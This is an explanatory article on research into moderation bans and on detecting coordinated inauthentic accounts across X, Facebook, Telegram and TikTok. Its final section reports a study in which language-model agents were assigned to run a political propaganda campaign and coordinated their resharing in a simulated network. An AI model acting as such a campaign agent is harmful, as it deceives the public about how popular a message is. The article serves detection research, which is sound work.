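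Messages can spread to other platforms even when their author does not move there. In *Twitter flagged Donald Trump’s tweets with election misinformation* (2021), Sanderson, Brown and colleagues examined 1,149 political tweets that Trump posted between 1 November 2020 and 8 January 2021. Twitter had added warning labels to 303 of them and blocked people from retweeting, liking or replying to another 16. The team then searched for the same messages in public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit.

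Blocking tweets on Twitter stopped the retweets, usually within an hour. But on all three other platforms, people posted the blocked messages more often than the labelled or untouched ones. On Twitter, the labelled tweets spread further than the untouched ones.

The study shows that Twitter's block did not keep the messages off other platforms, but not that the block made them more popular there. Twitter may have acted on the messages that were going to spread most anyway, since the 16 blocked tweets were already gaining retweets faster than the others in their first hour. Sixteen messages is also a very small sample, and the pattern was inconsistent, with posts containing the blocked messages getting the most engagement on Facebook and the least on Instagram.

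### Testing bans on simulated users

In a simulation, researchers can compare outcomes with and without suspensions, which they can't do for the real events of January 2021. The CARISMA team planned to make such comparisons in a simulated social network. Luceri told Cohen that they wanted to compare removing a post with suspending its author temporarily or permanently, and to vary the delay before acting from an hour to a week. They also wanted to test nudges that encourage people to share better information.

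In *If It Looks Like a User* (2026), Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, including Luceri and Giordano, tested permanent bans in a simulation. The Swiss grant behind CARISMA partly funded the work. The simulated users follow one another, and each has a feed that mixes posts from the accounts they follow with trending posts. They write new posts or reshare ones from their feeds with fixed probabilities.

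The team adjusted the simulation to match 819,952 real tweets and retweets about vaccines by 74,234 Italian users. They rated the quality of this content by the reliability of the websites it linked to. The simulation reproduced some features well, including the share of new posts as opposed to reshares (58 per cent, against 55 per cent in the real data). It did worse on timing. The typical delay before a post's first reshare was 4.9 hours in the simulation, compared with about six minutes in the real data.

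They then banned the five users, out of 50,000, who appeared to spread the most low-quality content, and repeated this on 30 simulated networks. For comparison, they took a run without bans and deleted the five users' later activity. Researchers often use this shortcut on real data, but it assumes that a ban wouldn't have changed how anyone else behaved.

The team chose the five users in four ways. The TASH-Index ranks users higher if others have often reshared their posts, especially recently. The random forest, a machine-learning model, combines several signs of harmful behaviour. Of the other two methods, one counts low-quality reshares and the other identifies users who share the same things as many others.

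| Method of choosing the five users | Fall in low-quality content, by deleting their activity afterwards | Fall when the ban took place during the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| TASH-Index | 7.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Random forest | 7.4 points | 6.6 points |
| Count of reshares | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Similarity to other users | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |

For the two effective methods, the shortcut overestimated the benefit of a ban, although the result for the random forest was only borderline significant. After the main spreaders were banned, the remaining users reshared low-quality posts from other sources, which cancelled about 21 per cent of the predicted benefit for the TASH-Index and 12 per cent for the random forest.

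Verdolotti and colleagues concluded that estimates made by deleting users from old data should be treated as an upper limit on what a ban can achieve. That holds in their simulation but may not on a real platform, because the simulated users cannot leave. The Nature study found that some people who spread misinformation quit Twitter after the suspensions, and such departures would make a real ban more effective than these estimates suggest.

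The comparison with real data does not settle this. The team showed that deleting the top spreaders had similar effects on the Italian tweets and on the simulated ones. But nobody had banned those Italian users, so there was no real reaction to compare with the simulated one. A better test would be to simulate a ban that really happened, such as Twitter's in January 2021, and check whether the remaining users behaved as predicted.

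Some researchers are trying to make the simulated users more realistic. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) introduces COSMOS, a simulation in which language models write the posts and comments. COSMOS runs a conversation once without moderation and once with it, keeping everything else the same. The simulated users can read messages from moderators, so researchers can test warnings as well as bans. But a language model may not react to a warning as an angry person would, so researchers also need to check this approach against real cases.

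The simulator that Verdolotti and colleagues used covers only one platform, so its banned users cannot take their followers to Telegram or Gab. It can estimate how much other users on the same platform would offset a ban's benefit, but not how much harmful content would move to other platforms. Verdolotti and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Murdock, Carley and Yağan that simulates moderation across several platforms.

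## How to find accounts that coordinate across platforms

Accounts can coordinate openly, as when a political party asks its local branches to post the same slogan, or while pretending to be unconnected, which misleads people about how popular a message is. Meta's definition of "coordinated inauthentic behavior" covers only the deceptive kind and treats fake accounts as central, according to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026). Outside researchers usually can't see who controls an account, so they look for accounts that behave unusually alike and then have to work out whether anyone is being deceptive.

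Cinus and colleagues searched for accounts that coordinated across X, Facebook and Telegram before the 2024 US election. They collected posts from May and June 2024 that contained election keywords, such as candidates' names. They counted Facebook pages, Facebook groups and Telegram channels as accounts.

| Platform | Accounts | Posts | Different links |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 178,379 | 6,021,428 | 582,052 |
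| Telegram | 15,537 | 4,309,880 | 2,087,078 |
| Facebook | 6,137 | 46,310 | 15,009 |

The Facebook sample, from the now-closed CrowdTangle, is far smaller than the other two, so the study says least about Facebook.

### Measuring how alike two accounts are

The team compared accounts mainly by the links they shared. They kept accounts that had shared at least 10 different links, and they expanded any shortened addresses. They dropped the most common links and those that appeared fewer than five times.

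They then weighted the links with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), in which a link counts for more if the account shared it often and for less if many other accounts shared it. In a simple version, the second part is the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the link. Among 10,000 accounts, a link shared by five of them gets a weight of 7.6, and a link shared by 1,000 gets 2.3. The comparison multiplies the two accounts' weights for each link, so having the rare link in common counts about 11 times as much as having the popular one.

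Cosine similarity turns two accounts' weighted links into a score from 0, for no links in common, to 1, for the same links in the same proportions. If every link had equal weight, the score would be the number of links in common divided by the square root of the product of the two accounts' link totals. Two accounts with 12 links each and 9 in common would score 9/√(12 × 12) = 0.75. If one of them had shared 40 links instead, the same overlap would score 9/√(12 × 40), or about 0.41, because the other account would not have shared most of those 40 links.

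Cinus and colleagues used these scores to build similarity networks, where a higher score between two accounts means a stronger connection. They made one network for each platform and another with connections only between accounts on different platforms.

They also compared the text of posts, but only within each platform. Some platforms limit the length of posts, and people write differently in a Telegram chat than on X or Facebook, so two accounts pushing the same story on different platforms might get a low similarity score. A language model converted each post into numbers that represent its meaning, so posts could match even if they used different words. The team counted a match only if the posts appeared within a day of each other.

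### Deciding which accounts to flag

Many people share a few of the same links by chance, so the researchers removed weak connections and then accounts with low eigenvector centrality. An account scores high on this measure if it has strong connections to many accounts that also score high. They reasoned that a campaign uses several accounts that all resemble one another, whereas an ordinary user may resemble only one or two others.

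To set the cut-offs for links, the team looked at density, the share of possible connections that exist. Ten accounts can form 45 pairs, so a group of ten with 36 connections has a density of 0.8. The team tried many combinations of cut-offs and looked for a point where the lowest density among the remaining groups rose sharply. On Telegram, for example, it jumped from 0.18 to 0.87.

The resulting cut-offs differed greatly between platforms. On Telegram the team kept the strongest 1 per cent of connections and the most central 1 per cent of accounts. On X they kept 15 per cent of connections and 1 per cent of accounts, and on Facebook half of the connections and 55 per cent of accounts, so a flag on Facebook is much weaker evidence of unusual behaviour. For text they used fixed rules from earlier research, keeping connections with a similarity of at least 0.95 and the most central 0.5 per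 cent of accounts.

A cut-off based on rank, such as the top 1 per cent, will always select some accounts, even if nobody is coordinating.

Cinus and colleagues tested their method on data from 26 known information operations, with ordinary accounts for comparison. More than 90 per cent of the accounts they flagged belonged to an operation, but they found only about 10 per cent of the operations' accounts. They designed the method this way to avoid accusing innocent users. But a larger share of flagged accounts could be innocent in ordinary election posts, where operations probably make up a smaller share of accounts than in a dataset built around them.

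### How much did comparing platforms add?

The comparison between platforms appears to have produced most of the flagged accounts on Telegram and X.

| How the team found the accounts | Telegram | X | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared links within the platform | 33 | 19 | Not reported |
| Similar text within the platform | 57 | 221 | 16 |
| All methods combined | 233 | 764 | 25 |

The two searches within Telegram found at most 90 channels, so at least 143 must have come from comparing links between platforms. The same subtraction leaves at least 524 accounts on X. The paper and its appendix do not break down the totals, but no other part of the method could have supplied these accounts.

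A search within one platform can miss accounts that coordinate across platforms. For example, a Telegram channel might share 20 links, while one X account shares ten of them and a second X account shares the other ten. If every link has equal weight, each X account has a similarity of 0.71 to the channel, but the two X accounts have a similarity of 0 to each other, so a search within X would not connect them.

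Someone running a campaign might divide up the links this way, but the two X accounts could also belong to strangers who read the same busy channel, or the same news site as the channel's owner. The accounts in the combined network linked most often to The Gateway Pundit, sharing it 23,513 times, and that far-right site has many genuine readers.

The figures of 143 and 524 therefore don't reliably measure what single-platform studies miss. The team also chose separate cut-offs for the comparison between platforms, so some of these accounts may have narrowly missed a stricter cut-off on their own platform. Using the same minimum similarity score for every comparison would give a fairer estimate. Cinus and colleagues warn that similarity scores are distributed differently on each platform, and that combining the networks could favour some platforms over others.

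Most cross-platform connections were between Telegram and X. The Facebook accounts remained largely separate, perhaps because the data included so few of them.

### Russian links, QAnon and AI-written text

The 33 Telegram channels linked most often to Ruptly (2,117 times) and its owner, the Russian state broadcaster RT (1,941 times). Accounts in the combined network also linked to seven websites on a list of Russian state-affiliated media. Cinus and colleagues describe this as evidence of potential foreign interference, with Russian media promoted systematically on both Telegram and X.

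The evidence is much stronger for Telegram than for X. The 19 X accounts shared Fox News 880 times and no other site more than 13 times. None of the five most shared sites in the combined network was Russian, and the team did not report how often X accounts linked to the Russian sites.

Even on Telegram, the links do not show that anyone in Russia directed the channels. Many of the channels promoted conspiracy theories about vaccines and 5G, and an owner who distrusts Western news may link to RT without anyone asking. Payments or shared control of accounts would be better evidence. The people who shared removed YouTube videos in 2020 were also very active, with no apparent state backing.

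Among the 57 Telegram channels with similar text, 1.66 per cent of content contained a keyword associated with QAnon, compared with 0.12 per cent for organic channels. The 57 channels made up only 0.36 per cent of channels, but they used the QAnon slogan "WWG1WGA" 1,260 times, more than twice as often as all the organic channels together. Part of this difference may come from the method, which looks for similar text and so is more likely to pick out channels that repeat the same slogan.

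Coordinated accounts received less engagement than organic ones on all three platforms, though the gap was small on X and Facebook. Major news outlets and influencers in the organic group raised its engagement. These counts do not show whether readers believed the posts or how much of the engagement came from other coordinated accounts.

The team also used a program to detect AI-written text. On Telegram, coordinated channels used more of it than organic ones. On Facebook, organic accounts used more, and on X the two groups differed little. On a test set of Telegram posts, half of them written by AI, 96 per cent of the posts the program flagged were AI-written, and it found about 60 per cent of the AI-written posts. That implies it wrongly flagged about 2.5 per cent of human posts. If only one in 20 posts outside the test set were AI-written, 56 per cent of the posts it flagged would be AI-written.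 The comparison between groups is more reliable than the estimated amounts of AI-written text, provided that the program makes mistakes equally often for both groups.

### Similar accounts that are not deceptive

All 16 Facebook accounts with similar text belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network that posts under its own name. Its pages repeated the same announcements, as any media company's might. Cinus and colleagues found nothing misleading in the posts apart from one doubtful story about Joe Biden. The accounts were clearly coordinated, but the study gives no reason to call them inauthentic.

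The Facebook pages found through shared links were also open about their purpose. They promoted Go Right News and the "Gays for Trump" movement, and one described itself as a movement's official page.

The 19 X accounts may not have been coordinated. The team took the religious and conservative themes common to their profiles as a further sign of coordination, but many regular Fox News readers would describe themselves the same way. If such readers all share the day's main Fox stories, their links will match without any agreement between them.

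To deal with such cases, researchers need to know how much similarity would arise by chance among people with the same interests. Cinus and colleagues left a statistical test for this to future work. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) proposes such a baseline, which combines several signs of coordination. It would help with the Fox News readers but not with The Young Turks, whose pages do act together. Showing that accounts are deceptive takes other evidence, such as false identities or hidden ownership.

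### A network of fake news sites

In *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024) looked for coordinated accounts by comparing the links shared in 17.8 million tweets by 2.7 million users from May to July 2024. The data came only from X, but the researchers followed the links to other sites. In the May tweets they found 34 accounts that formed a dense group, separate from the other users, and they later added six more that shared very similar links.

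Fifteen of the 34 accounts had the same misspelled sentence in their profiles: "Are you tired of fake news? clik on the link below". The accounts promoted six websites presented as news outlets, four of which had identical content under different names. These four sites carried the logo of a YouTube channel that some of the X accounts also advertised. Four accounts posted AI-generated images that mocked Biden or glorified Trump.

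An ordinary group of Trump supporters would have no obvious reason to run four copies of one news site. The copied sites and profiles make deception far more likely here than in the Fox News case, although Minici and colleagues did not establish who was behind the network.

By 25 October 2024, X had suspended eight of the 34 accounts and restricted two. The six websites were offline, but the YouTube channel was still active and had received over 30,000 engagements.

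Minici and colleagues concluded that the campaign had caught on with other users. More than 500 accounts had shared the sites by 1 July, and tweets linking to them averaged 5,600 a day before falling to about 1,000. But the higher rate is about 11 tweets a day per account, which is a lot for casual readers. Since the method misses many coordinated accounts, some of the 500 may have belonged to the campaign.

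### Adapting the method to TikTok

Neither of these studies compared videos, and TikTok users seldom share links. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025), Luceri, Salkar and colleagues therefore tested other signs of coordination on 793,000 election videos that 238,000 users posted in August and September 2024. They built a separate similarity network for each sign and inspected the resulting groups by hand.

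Three signs worked well:

- **The same hashtags in the same order.** In August this identified 68 accounts whose usernames all began with a presidential candidate's name. They posted within five minutes of one another, and their videos carried the same watermark. More than a third of the videos had AI-generated voices.
- **Links to the same websites.** This identified 16 accounts in August and 33 in September, all promoting a film about a candidate.
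- **Posting at the same time.** This found more of the accounts promoting the film, as well as groups with other aims. One sold both Republican and Democratic merchandise, and another asked for donations to families in Gaza, often through different PayPal links.

A second group of 68 accounts, found through hashtags in September, posted split-screen videos with political footage on one side and something unrelated, such as chocolate-making, on the other. Luceri and colleagues suspected that the split screen was meant to stop TikTok from recognising the footage as a copy. Twenty-one of these accounts had usernames consisting of "user" and a long number.

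Comparing what people said in the videos did not work, because so many users post clips of the same speeches and news reports. TikTok lets users place their own video beside or after someone else's, but people mostly did this to argue with politicians or their supporters. The accounts linked by comments and video replies belonged to people with strong political views, but showed no other signs of working together.

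The team tried different cut-offs and reported the clearest groups they found. This is reasonable for a first study, but they did not test the method on known TikTok campaigns, so its error rate is unknown. They also warned that such tools could label genuine activism as inauthentic, and that someone could use them to suppress dissent.

A separate team at Uppsala University ran into the same difficulty. In *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025) studied 24,463 TikTok videos from the two weeks before the 2024 European election in Germany. Matching hashtags led them to suspicious accounts that had similar usernames and stopped posting after the election, but also to the open campaign of Volt, a small party, and to people who used a party's hashtag to criticise that party. Another large group had used the same song, which was popular on the German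 far right, and seemed to be real supporters.

Luceri and colleagues found that posting within minutes of one another was a useful sign of coordination, but Wohlert and colleagues got clearer groups by counting how often accounts posted the same thing. When Wohlert's team used a narrow time limit, they missed much of each group because similar videos often appeared over a longer period.

### Campaigns run by AI agents

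People running a campaign may soon leave the coordination to AI. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), including Luceri, simulated a social network with 50 agents, all using the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. The researchers tested three versions, running each three times. In the first, the ten campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they regularly agreed on a joint strategy. The similarity of the posts they reshared, measured with TF-IDF and cosine similarity, rose from 0.28 to 0.31 and then 0.35, compared with 0.11 for ordinary users. On several other measures, knowing their teammates made them coordinate almost as closely as planning together did. This suggests that platforms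 can still detect such campaigns by comparing how accounts behave, even if each post looks genuine, which is what the researchers recommended in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026). But the agents were not trying to avoid detection, and agents that use the same model are likely to write similarly. Even so, the average similarity of the campaigners' own posts was 0.89 to 0.91, below the 0.95 cut-off in the 2024 election study, though the two scores may not be directly comparable. Luceri told Ballon that platforms may also have a commercial reason not to search too hard for bots, since removing them could reduce the number of active users.
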